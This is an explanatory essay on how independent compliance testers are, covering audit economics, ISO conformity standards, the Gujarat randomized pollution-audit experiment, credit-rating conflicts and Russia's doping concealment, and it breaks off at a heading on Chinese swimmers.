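# Independence of Compliance Testing Bodies, from Sport and Industry to AI Auditors

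## What independence means for a body that tests compliance

Compliance testing means checking whether a person, a product or an organisation meets a stated rule. Anti-doping laboratories analyse athletes' samples, scrutineers measure racing cars, certifiers examine building products, and accountants audit company books. In the last few years, outside evaluators have also begun to check what AI companies claim about the safety of their models. Any organisation that does this work is a testing body, and the athlete, company or developer it checks is the tested party.

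Testing bodies nearly always depend on somebody with a stake in the result. A manufacturer may choose and pay its own certifier, or a government may fund the laboratory that tests its national team. People usually demand that the tester be independent, which can mean two things. Independence in fact is freedom from pressure that would change a finding, while independence in appearance is a set of arrangements that lets outsiders believe in that freedom. A tester can have one without the other. For example, an auditor who owns shares in her client may be honest, but investors have no way of knowing it.

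### Why outsiders need testers

A tenant cannot tell how the panels on her building would burn, and an investor cannot tell whether a company's reported profits are real. The people who made the panels or kept the accounts know much more. Economists call this gap information asymmetry, and it gives outsiders a reason to doubt what insiders say about themselves.

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out an argument that Simunic had made earlier with Dopuch about why companies buy audits. Managers know whether they are honest, but investors don't. A manager can signal her honesty by paying for a costly audit from a credible auditor. She can also use the audit to constrain her own conduct, because it makes self-serving decisions harder to hide behind misleading accounts. This argument makes the client-pays model, in which the tested party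 chooses and pays its own tester, seem less strange. An honest company profits when others believe it, so it has a reason to pay for an audit.

Investors cannot see the details of the audit either, so Dopuch and Simunic concluded that its credibility has to depend on something outsiders can observe, such as the auditor's name. Investors then have to trust the auditor rather than the company.

### The standard vocabulary

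Testing bodies in many industries share a set of terms, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) maintains with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies assessments by who does them. First-party assessment is done by the provider of the product or by the organisation under assessment. Second-party assessment is done by someone with an interest in the product as a user, such as a purchaser. Regulators also count as second parties because they act for consumers and the public. Third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. An outside consultant who carries out a company's internal audits under that company's control is not independent, and the work is still first-party assessment.

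The activities have separate names:

- Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, for example the concentration of a steroid in a urine sample.
- Inspection is the examination of an item to determine whether it conforms, using professional judgement where the requirement is a general one.
- An audit gathers information and evaluates objectively how far something meets requirements that somebody fixed beforehand.
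- Certification is a third party's statement that a product, process or other object has met its requirements. When the maker issues the statement itself, the term is declaration.
- Accreditation is a third party's statement about the testing body: that it is competent, impartial and consistent.

ISO cautions that none of these statements is by itself a legal guarantee. It also distinguishes impartiality (objectivity about the outcome) from independence (freedom from another's control or authority). A tester can have one without the other, and standards for different kinds of testing body emphasize them to different degrees.

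Laboratories work to ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), which emphasises impartiality. A laboratory must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its work, and it must keep checking its ownership, finances, contracts and staff relationships for risks to its impartiality. It may keep a risky relationship if it can show how it eliminates or minimises the risk.

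Inspection bodies face more explicit rules on independence under ISO/IEC 17020. A new edition came out on 27 March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to move to it, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a page from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body. The new edition replaces the old classes of independence, A, B and C, with two, Type A and Type non-A. *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from NATA, the Australian accreditation body, sets out the conditions for each. A Type A body and its staff may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect, or similar competing items. The body also may not have ownership, management or contractual links that would let a company in that business influence a result. It must be independent of purchasers and regulators as well as manufacturers. A Type non-A body can be part of the company whose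 products it inspects, provided the company separates inspection from its other activities and, as a rule, the same person does not both make and inspect an item.

None of the Type A conditions forbids the inspected company from choosing and paying the inspector. The Italian accreditation body ACCREDIA (2019) addresses fees in a neighbouring field, the certification of management systems, where the standard treats client payment as a potential threat to impartiality. Yet ACCREDIA's committee judged it acceptable for a certifier to have only one client, as long as the certifier covers this in its own risk analysis. The committee ruled out advising a client on its management system and owning more than a minor shareholding in a certified company. It was therefore stricter about advice and ownership than about income, although income is surely the larger temptation for a certifier with one client.

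### Five questions to ask of any tester

A label such as "third-party" or "Type A" is therefore only a partial guide to how a testing body would behave under pressure. Five questions are a better guide, and they apply equally to anti-doping laboratories and AI auditors.

1. Who appoints the tester? A company that picks from a market of certifiers can pick the most lenient.
2. Who pays? Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, a certifier must at least describe on request how it obtains its financial support. The clauses appear in a checklist from USDA (2019), the US Department of Agriculture.
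3. Who grants access? The certifier's contract must oblige the client to arrange access to documents, equipment, sites, staff and subcontractors. The right to look thus rests on an agreement with the tested party.
4. Who controls publication? By default the certifier must keep what it learns confidential unless the client agrees otherwise or has already published it, and it must tell the client in advance what it intends to make public.
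5. Who can remove or defund the tester? This can be the client, a minister, a sports federation or a parliament, and it need not be whoever made the appointment.

The certification standard also requires each certifier to have an internal mechanism, often a committee, that advises on impartiality and in which no single interest predominates. If management ignores its advice, USDA's text gives the committee the right to go to the authorities or the accreditation body, but it must still respect the client's confidentiality. These clauses date from 2012. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, is taking comments on a draft of the next edition until 28 October 2026.

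### Four kinds of dependence

The answers to the five questions point to different weaknesses, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The most obvious kind of dependence is commercial, when the tester needs the tested party's fees or hopes for more of them. Political dependence arises when a government or governing body appoints the tester's leaders, sets its budget or can abolish it. A state laboratory that takes no money from the companies it tests may still hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses its minister.

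A tester's dependence on the tested party for information is easier to overlook. The tester sees what that party shows it and, where the technology is complicated, may also need that party's engineers to explain it. Delegation, the transfer of approval work to the tested party's own staff or to a private body, increases this dependence, as when Boeing employees did part of the US aviation regulator's work on the 737 MAX.

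Shared careers and a shared outlook can also weaken independence. Testers and the people they test often trained in the same places, move between the same employers and have similar ideas about which risks are serious. ACCREDIA lists "familiarity" among its risks to impartiality, alongside self-interest, intimidation and checking one's own work. Cooling-off periods address part of the problem but do little about the shared outlook. Under ISO/IEC 17065, someone who has advised on a product must wait before reviewing it for certification, and certifiers often set the wait at two years.

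If such dependence becomes entrenched, it may lead to regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. The best-known version of the idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture does not require bribery. Officials who rely on an industry for data, expect to work in it later and hear from its lobbyists every week may come to see its interests as common sense. Capture is a lasting condition of the whole body, unlike the misconduct of an auditor who softens one report to keep a fee. It is hard to prove, because an overseer that sides with industry may simply agree with it on the merits.

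### Why future fees weaken reporting

Commercial dependence, at least, has a reasonably exact theory, which comes from the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo. Her 1981 paper, *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the market-assessed probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. The other, by DeFond and Zhang in 2014, more loosely defines audit quality as greater assurance of high-quality financial reporting.

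The value of DeAngelo's version is that it splits quality into two factors:

quality = chance of discovery × chance of reporting what one discovers

Suppose an auditor finds 90% of breaches and reports half of those it finds. Its quality, the share of all breaches it reports, is 45%. Perfect detection would raise that only to 50%, because the auditor would still report half of what it found. Detection depends mostly on competence and reporting mostly on independence, although a tester who would rather not find anything can also look less hard.

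In another 1981 paper, summarised by Simunic and Stein, DeAngelo links future fees to weaker reporting. An auditor learns a client's business over time, so later audits cost less than the first. Rival auditors therefore bid for new clients below the first year's cost, a practice known as low-balling. The winner expects to recover the loss in later years, when fees exceed costs. If the client leaves early, the auditor loses those profits, so a client can put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave.

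DeAngelo also saw a force in the other direction, because an auditor who cheats for one client risks losing all its others if the truth comes out. The future fees from those other clients act as a "collateral bond" for honesty, and a large firm has posted a larger bond. Simunic and Stein were not fully persuaded. They pointed out that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, and they found the connection between a larger bond and better *discovery* of breaches very vague.

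### A simple inequality

The trade-off fits in one line. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers. An auditor has found a breach and must choose between an honest fail and a false pass. Let V be the future profit from the client, q the chance that an honest fail loses the client, p the chance that someone catches a false pass, and L the loss to the auditor if that happens. An honest fail leaves the auditor with an expected (1 − q) × V. A false pass keeps the client but carries an expected loss, leaving V − p × L. Honesty pays better when

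p × L > q × V

If V = 100,000, q = 0.6 and L = 500,000, the right-hand side is 60,000, so p must exceed 60,000 / 500,000, or 12%. If exposure also costs the auditor twenty other clients worth 100,000 each, L rises to 2.5 million and the threshold drops to 2.4%. Those other clients serve as DeAngelo's collateral bond. A tester that could close after a scandal and lose only 50,000 would do better to pass the client even if exposure were certain.

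If the client cannot dismiss the auditor, q is zero and any positive p is enough. Random assignment of auditors, which researchers tried in Gujarat, works partly by lowering q. So does mandatory rotation, which requires a company to change audit firms after a fixed term. Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) expect rotation to shift bargaining power to the auditor, who no longer has to fear that a tough report will drive the client away. But they think an auditor with no continuing involvement may also lose interest when it should be sceptical.

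The evidence is mixed on whether the fear of losing a client softens reports. *Does Size Matter* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) looked at local offices of the Big Five accounting firms, where one client can matter a great deal. In a letter submitting the study to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Francis wrote that the offices were tougher on their larger clients, which had less discretion in their accounting and were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive as going concerns. Francis held a research chair named after KPMG, one of the five firms. The result is compatible with the inequality, since a large client raises both V and L, as its collapse would bring bigger lawsuits and worse publicity. But these auditors had a lot to lose, and it would be rash to expect the same from a small certifier that nobody is likely to sue.

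An experiment points the other way. In *Contingent economic rents*, 73 audit partners from four of the Big Five worked through a case in which the researchers varied whether the auditor had low-balled and whether it earned non-audit income from the client. The prospect of future income made the partners more eager to keep the client, and this influenced how they interpreted the evidence before they reached a decision. The inequality describes a more deliberate process, in which the auditor knows the truth and decides whether to report it, but a partner who has already convinced herself that the client is right never faces that decision.

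The model has other gaps. It starts after the auditor has found the breach, so it doesn't cover testers who miss a breach because they are incompetent or because the tested party kept them from the relevant records. It treats p as given, although a tested party that controls publication can lower it. The model also doesn't account well for political pressure. A public laboratory with no client or profit to protect may still have good reason to keep quiet, because a government that dislikes a finding can replace the laboratory's director or cut its budget.

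## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays pollution auditors

If the inequality in the last section is right, auditors should report more honestly when clients cannot dismiss them and when someone repeats their measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this on private firms that measure industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change who chose, paid and checked the auditors at about half of 473 plants. The other plants kept the client-pays model. The researchers then had the pollution measured again to see how truthfully the auditors in each group had reported it.

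### The audit market before the experiment

In 1995 farmers sued the Gujarat state government for failing to stop factories dumping waste into the Kharicut irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board had about 20,000 plants to monitor and too few staff to inspect them all. This background comes from *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, a development-research funder that supported the experiment.

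Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. A team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and boiler-stack gases, and sent its report to the plant and the board. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Auditors, plants and officials still agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though Gujarat already had licensing and mandatory rotation, two common remedies for the client-pays model.

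The low price of audits suggested why. Control plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. In interviews, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

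The board hardly used the reports, and manufacturers cited this when they asked the High Court to scrap the scheme. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), the court ruled against them in 2010 and ordered the board to act on the audits.

### What the researchers changed

The team began with the board's list of 2,771 small and medium plants with high pollution potential around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They selected 633 that seemed to fall under the audit rule and, just before the 2009 audit season, randomly assigned half to the new system. They then collected better information about each plant and dropped those that were not subject to the rule, using the same criteria in both groups. This left 233 plants in the treatment group and 240 in the control group. About nine in ten of the plants that filed audits made textiles.

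For two years, each plant in the treatment group had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit. The researchers raised the pool's money for the study, so they did not test whether plants would pay into one.

The third change was the back-check, in which staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, for the same pollutants and at the same points in the plant. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the original visit. The colleges held licences for a different class of plant, so they never competed for the work they were checking. Auditors knew that back-checks would happen, but in the first year nobody had specified a penalty for doing badly.

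In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant. They averaged these gaps for water and for air, and then combined the two:

score = (average water gap + average air gap) / 2

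A score of 0 meant that the auditor's and back-checker's readings agreed on average, and a negative score meant that the auditor's were too low. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Audit firms with spare capacity could keep working for control plants under the usual system. Nine of the 42 firms worked under both systems in the first year, as did 15 of 34 in the second. This overlap later let the researchers compare the same firm's work under each system.

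### How the back-checks measured lying

A single mismatch between two readings proves little, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day. But an honest auditor's readings should be higher than the back-checker's about as often as they are lower. To find out whether errors were biased in one direction under the old system, the researchers had the same colleges back-check a sample of control plants late in the second year. They did not warn the auditors or share the results with the board.

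The pattern was clearest for suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust from a boiler stack, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 7% of control plants as over the limit, while the back-checkers found 59% over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors seem to have written down figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. They also reported fewer very clean plants than the back-checkers found, perhaps because making up a reading just under the limit costs less than documenting one far below it.

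The compliance rows in this table cover eight air and water pollutants, and their figures come from adding up the paper's regression estimates.

| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, control plants | 84.5% | 55.7% |
| Readings within the limit, treatment plants | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, control plants | 73% | 19% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, treatment plants | 39% | 14% |

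At control plants, then, about 44 of every 100 readings were actually over the limit, and auditors reported about 16. If all 16 reports were correct, the auditors' quality in DeAngelo's sense (the share of breaches that an auditor discovers and reports) was about 35%. At treatment plants it was about 86%. The researchers' main finding was that false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some readings still bunched under the limit, so the new system had not made every auditor honest.

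The auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit, but the back-checks did not. Both would have clustered there if plants had cleaned up only as far as the law required, or if officials had set the limit where most plants already were. Staging by the plants is harder to rule out. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day, whereas the back-checkers came unannounced. Some of the gap between the two sets of readings at control plants may therefore be due to deception by the plant rather than the auditor. I don't think staging accounts for most of the gap, given the cut-price audits and the odd distribution of the auditors' readings. It also can't explain why the gap shrank at treatment plants, which had the same notice of visits and, if anything, more reason to stage them.

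Better auditors might also have ended up with the plants in the treatment group. To check this, the researchers compared reports by the same audit firms under both systems. Within each firm, readings from plants in the treatment group were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The within-firm result is weaker for the gap between audit and back-check readings, which measures lying more directly. Auditors in the control group reported readings 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and in the full comparison the treatment reduced that gap by about 0.21 standard deviations. The within-firm estimate of the reduction was 0.15, with a margin of error too wide to rule out zero.

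### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers had pollution measured at 408 of the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the treatment group than at those in the control group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. In the paper, though, the fall is concentrated in water pollution, and the estimate for air is close to zero.

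A few very dirty plants also had a large influence on the average. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They argue against capping because these plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also high. Still, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The worst polluters seem to have reduced their pollution but remained above the limit.

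This is probably because the board rarely took severe action against plants slightly over the limit, so those plants had little to fear from an honest auditor. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. When the reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes another experiment that the same economists ran alongside this one. They doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required that the extra visits be random. Compliance barely improved, apparently because the board's officials already knew where the extreme violators were and random visits mostly missed them. Randomness therefore helped much more when it took the choice of auditor away from the plant than when it decided which plants to inspect.

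About 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit in the first year, and better auditors cannot help with a plant that does not file one. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant against benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

### Which part of the package worked

Plants in the treatment group got random assignment, pooled fees, higher pay and back-checks all at once, and the sample was too small to test them separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers argue persuasively that the parts depend on each other, though the experiment did not test this. If plants could still choose, they would keep looking for a lenient auditor even if the fee came from a pool. An assigned auditor whose work nobody checked could collect the fee and take a bribe as well. Assignment would also achieve little if the fee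 were too low to pay for the sampling.

Accuracy pay is the exception, because it started later. During 2009, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the treatment group fell gradually, presumably because the plants were cleaning up. When the new pay began at the start of 2010, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. The rise looks like an effect of the new pay, but the timing was not random. The researchers had also just reassigned the plants and shown auditors how the scoring formula worked by applying it to each auditor's first-year readings. Part of the rise may have come from auditors learning how closely someone was checking their figures.

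Back-checks may also make reporting more accurate on their own. During the surprise round at control plants, audit firms that had recently been back-checked began to report more accurately at those plants, where they had previously had no reason to expect a back-check. The researchers treat this finding as tentative.

Higher pay alone is the least plausible explanation for the improvement. Auditors in the treatment group were paid about 21,000 rupees more than the usual price, but doing the work properly cost an estimated 26,000 rupees more than skipping it. The extra income could also have funded better work at every plant a firm audited, yet firms improved mainly where the new rules applied. Higher pay may still have helped in combination with back-checks, by giving auditors more to lose.

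How well this would transfer is uncertain. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* calls it reasonable to assume that adapted versions would produce similar results in other audit markets. But Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries, and that even in Gujarat the effect might fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. I think back-checks were also unusually easy in Gujarat, because a second team could put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later. Testers of management systems or AI models may not be able to repeat a measurement so easily.

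### What survived in Gujarat

The board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but the audit scheme was based on a court order, and the High Court did not consent until 2015. From that year the board assigned auditors at random and set their fees. J-PAL reports that new software made the assignments automatically, so neither officials nor auditors had any discretion. According to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), the board was still allotting auditors "through randomization" in April 2020.

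The central pool does not seem to have survived. Charotar University of Science and Technology's *Revenue generated from consultancy and corporate training during the last five years* reproduces several of the board's letters for 2020–21, each assigning the university to a named plant. In them, the board orders the plant to pay the auditor directly, on pain of legal action, and threatens to withdraw the auditor's recognition if it overcharges. This is a milder form of client payment, since the plant can neither choose the auditor nor legally withhold the fee. But because the plant still pays the auditor directly, a side payment would be easier to arrange than with a pool.

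3ie found that the board had still not introduced back-checks as of 2019. Officials were reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending academic auditors to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspects the reason was a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. The board was certainly short of staff. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of its 728 posts, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat.

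That office also examined 26 of the environmental audit reports from 2017 to 2019. It found mismatches between the auditors' air readings and the figures from the board's own inspections and from continuous monitors. Only one report had correctly calculated the total load of pollutants, and none of the reports was open to the public. The office concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated". Its review did not test the auditors' honesty, and readings from different days can differ innocently. But without back-checks the board has no good way to tell an innocent mismatch from a false report, so the 80% fall in false compliance cannot simply be credited to the scheme Gujarat now runs.

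Other states moved more slowly. An order from the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) set out a system close to the experimental design for plants in its "Orange" category. The board would pick auditors at random from a panel and pay them itself, and the larger plants would pay an annual audit fee of 25,000 rupees. In return, the plants would be exempt from routine inspection, an exemption the Gujarat experiment had not tested. Two years later, 3ie reported that neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also studied the model, had changed its system in practice.

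The central government adopted random assignment in August 2025. Its new national rules allow only registered auditors to carry out environmental audits and require that they be assigned at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, warns that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

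### Evidence from garages, factories and bonds

Observational evidence from other industries mostly agrees with the Gujarat results. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities. Drivers choose their facility and want to pass. Facilities with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Where the rules restrict prices, a garage cannot easily compete by charging less, so leniency is one of the few ways left to attract customers. The same problem could arise in any scheme that fixes fees but still lets the tested party choose its tester.

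Evidence on who pays auditors also comes from factory labour audits, which Western brands commission to find out whether their suppliers use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay workers. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and fewer when an individual auditor had been to the factory before. Less experienced, less trained and all-male teams also reported fewer. These conditions were not assigned at random, so factories that pay for their own audits may simply be better run, and a second visit may find fewer violations because the factory fixed some after the first.

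*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) makes a cleaner comparison. Credit rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. In the years between, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the expected fee was higher or the issuer's credit was weaker. A general change in how S&P rated bonds would not obviously produce that pattern. The study cannot show which agency's ratings were more accurate, and no one back-checked Moody's ratings either.

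Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies of rating agencies, both from 2011, with similar findings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency that rated complex debt securities. The team that monitored ratings internally was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the two predicted later downgrades.

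### Does reputation keep testers honest?

Some of the evidence supports DeAngelo's more hopeful argument that testers protect their reputations. In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation*, Covitz and Harrison (2003) found little sign that agencies delayed downgrades to please the issuers who paid them, and concluded that concern for reputation dominated. Their study predates the 2008 crisis, in which highly rated mortgage securities failed on a large scale, so it provides little evidence of how the agencies behaved when they gained a new and very profitable line of business. Even in Gujarat's corrupted market, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy were paid more.

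The effect of a tester's reputation depends on who acts on it. Bond investors want accurate ratings, but drivers want their cars to pass. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) found that Californian drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. A garage can therefore build a good reputation among drivers by being lenient.

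Concern for reputation also depends on having future profits to protect, and competition can reduce those profits. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch as a third large agency beside Moody's and S&P. As Fitch's market share grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have stronger incentives to be accurate in a concentrated market, but they cite recent American history as evidence that even a very concentrated market does not keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

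## The World Anti-Doping Agency, Russia and the Chinese swimmers

The Gujarat experiment improved pollution audits partly by no longer letting plants choose their auditors. Athletes have never chosen who tests them, but the testing bodies depend on governments and sports organisations, which want medals as well as clean sport. In Russia, the state used an accredited laboratory to hide doping by its athletes. In China, 23 swimmers tested positive in 2021 and received no sanction, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees the testing system, decided not to appeal. The United States later withdrew its financial support for WADA because of that decision.

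### Who does what

National anti-doping agencies, such as the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) and its Chinese counterpart CHINADA, plan tests on athletes in their own countries, collect the samples and decide what to do about a positive result. International sports federations do the same at international level, and many now hire the International Testing Agency (ITA), a non-profit foundation in Lausanne, to do it. WADA writes the World Anti-Doping Code, accredits the laboratories and checks whether national agencies follow the Code. It can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), also in Lausanne, when it thinks an agency has wrongly let an athlete off.

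Collectors divide each athlete's urine between an A bottle and a B bottle so that the athlete can ask for a second analysis. Eric Cottier, a former chief prosecutor of the Swiss canton of Vaud whom WADA hired to review the Chinese case, explains the next steps in his *Investigation Report* (2024). The agency in charge enters the athlete's name and the sample number in a WADA database called ADAMS, but the laboratory receives only the number. If the laboratory's first analysis finds a banned substance, it runs a more thorough one before recording the result. Nobody can delete or change an entry afterwards, and WADA, the national agency and the federation all receive an email about any positive result.

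For most banned substances, any amount in the sample counts as a violation, even if the athlete took it by accident. The athlete must then show that an innocent explanation is more likely than not. She may avoid a ban if she was not at fault, but she normally loses her results from the competition where she was tested.

The ITA describes itself as independent of sporting and political powers, but it is less separate from WADA. A WADA director attends the ITA's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to minutes published by the ITA (2026). A WADA-appointed panel also vetted the ITA's new chair, according to the ITA (2025). These links may help WADA supervise the ITA, but they make the ITA an unlikely check on WADA.

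### Who pays for WADA and who governs it

WADA has been a private foundation under Swiss law since 1999. Governments pay half of its core budget, and the Olympic movement, led by the International Olympic Committee (IOC), matches their contributions. Its highest authority is a 42-member Foundation Board, which delegates the running of the agency to a 16-member Executive Committee (WADA, 2025). Sport and governments have equal representation on the board, which grew from 38 members to add two elected representatives of athletes and two of national anti-doping agencies (Sport Resolutions, *WADA Foundation Board approves changes to Statutes and Governance Regulations*).

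The equal split prevents either side from controlling WADA alone, but both sides have athletes to protect. A sports minister can sit on the board of the agency that reviews her own country's doping cases.

### How Russia beat the tests

The Moscow laboratory, which WADA had accredited, belonged to a state body under Russia's Ministry of Sport. According to the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren, who later investigated for WADA, from 2011 the laboratory told the ministry about positive screening results before recording them. The deputy minister then decided whether to "save" the athlete. If he did, the laboratory entered a negative result in ADAMS. The ban on altering entries did not prevent this, because the entry was false from the start. Accreditation failed as a safeguard because it did not show that the laboratory's director was free to report the steroids it could detect. In DeAngelo's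 terms, the chance of discovery was high, but the ministry controlled the chance of reporting.

This method was too risky for the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where foreign scientists worked in the laboratory. McLaren found that the Russians swapped the urine instead:

1. In the months before the Games, selected athletes provided clean urine, which officers of the FSB, the Russian security service, kept frozen in a building beside the laboratory.
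2. After a test during the Games, the athlete photographed the form that showed the sample number and sent the picture to sports officials. The sample was then no longer anonymous.
3. At night, laboratory staff passed the bottles out of the secure area through a hole in the wall.
4. FSB officers opened the supposedly tamper-evident bottles. Staff replaced the urine and added salt or water so that its density matched the figure on the form.
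5. The bottles were back in place before the foreign scientists arrived in the morning.

The B sample is meant to protect against a mistake or a lie about the A sample, but it was useless here because the Russians had swapped both. The outside observers also failed as a safeguard because they did not watch the laboratory at night.

WADA had been warned years earlier by Vitaly Stepanov, who worked at Russia's national anti-doping agency and began writing to WADA in 2010. WADA said at the time that it had no power to run its own investigations, and one of its staff eventually put Stepanov in touch with Hajo Seppelt, a journalist at the German broadcaster ARD. Seppelt's documentary, shown in December 2014, featured Stepanov and his wife Yuliya, a runner who had secretly recorded coaches and athletes.

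WADA then appointed a commission under Dick Pound, its first president. In November 2015 the commission reported that Grigory Rodchenkov, the head of the Moscow laboratory, had destroyed more than 1,400 samples that WADA had told him to keep. It also found that international athletics officials had helped conceal doping cases, so the federation was no safeguard either. Rodchenkov fled to the United States and described the sample swaps at Sochi to the *New York Times* in May 2016.

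McLaren's two reports, in July and December 2016, relied on physical evidence as well as Rodchenkov's account. Forensic examiners using a microscope found scratches inside bottle caps. Some samples contained more salt than a human body could produce, and samples from two female ice hockey players contained male DNA. McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had taken part in the scheme or benefited from it.

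It was easier to prove that the scheme existed than to prove that a particular athlete had taken part. In February 2018 CAS annulled the penalties the IOC had imposed on 28 Russian athletes over the Sochi Olympics, because it found too little evidence against them individually.

### The altered data and the shorter sanction

The Moscow laboratory's records could have supplied some of that evidence. In September 2018 WADA's Executive Committee reinstated Russia's national anti-doping agency on condition that Russia hand over the records. WADA had relaxed its earlier demand that Russia publicly accept McLaren's findings, which many athletes saw as a political concession. WADA also gave up its main leverage by reinstating the agency before it had the data.

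WADA's team copied the records in January 2019. A whistleblower had already supplied a copy of the laboratory's database from 2015. When WADA's investigators compared the two, they found that someone had deleted hundreds of suspected positives and planted messages to discredit Rodchenkov. The comparison was a kind of back-check, and it worked because Russia did not control the whistleblower's copy.

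In December 2019 WADA imposed a four-year sanction that barred Russia's flag and anthem from major events. The Russian agency disputed it, and a year later CAS reduced the term to two years and relaxed some conditions. The arbitrators accepted that Russia had manipulated the data but cited proportionality and the next generation of Russian athletes. They added that the shorter term did not mean they approved of what Russia had done. The tribunal made the final decision on punishment, and WADA could not appeal simply because it thought two years was too lenient.

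The Russian agency still lacked full recognition in November 2026. Sport-Express's *У ВАДА больше нет претензий к законам России*, a hostile Russian account of that month's WADA board meeting, reports that WADA now accepts Russia's anti-doping law. It adds that WADA still wants to audit the agency in person but considers the trip unsafe because of the war. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said his trust in the agency remained very low.

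### Twenty-three positives at one swimming meet

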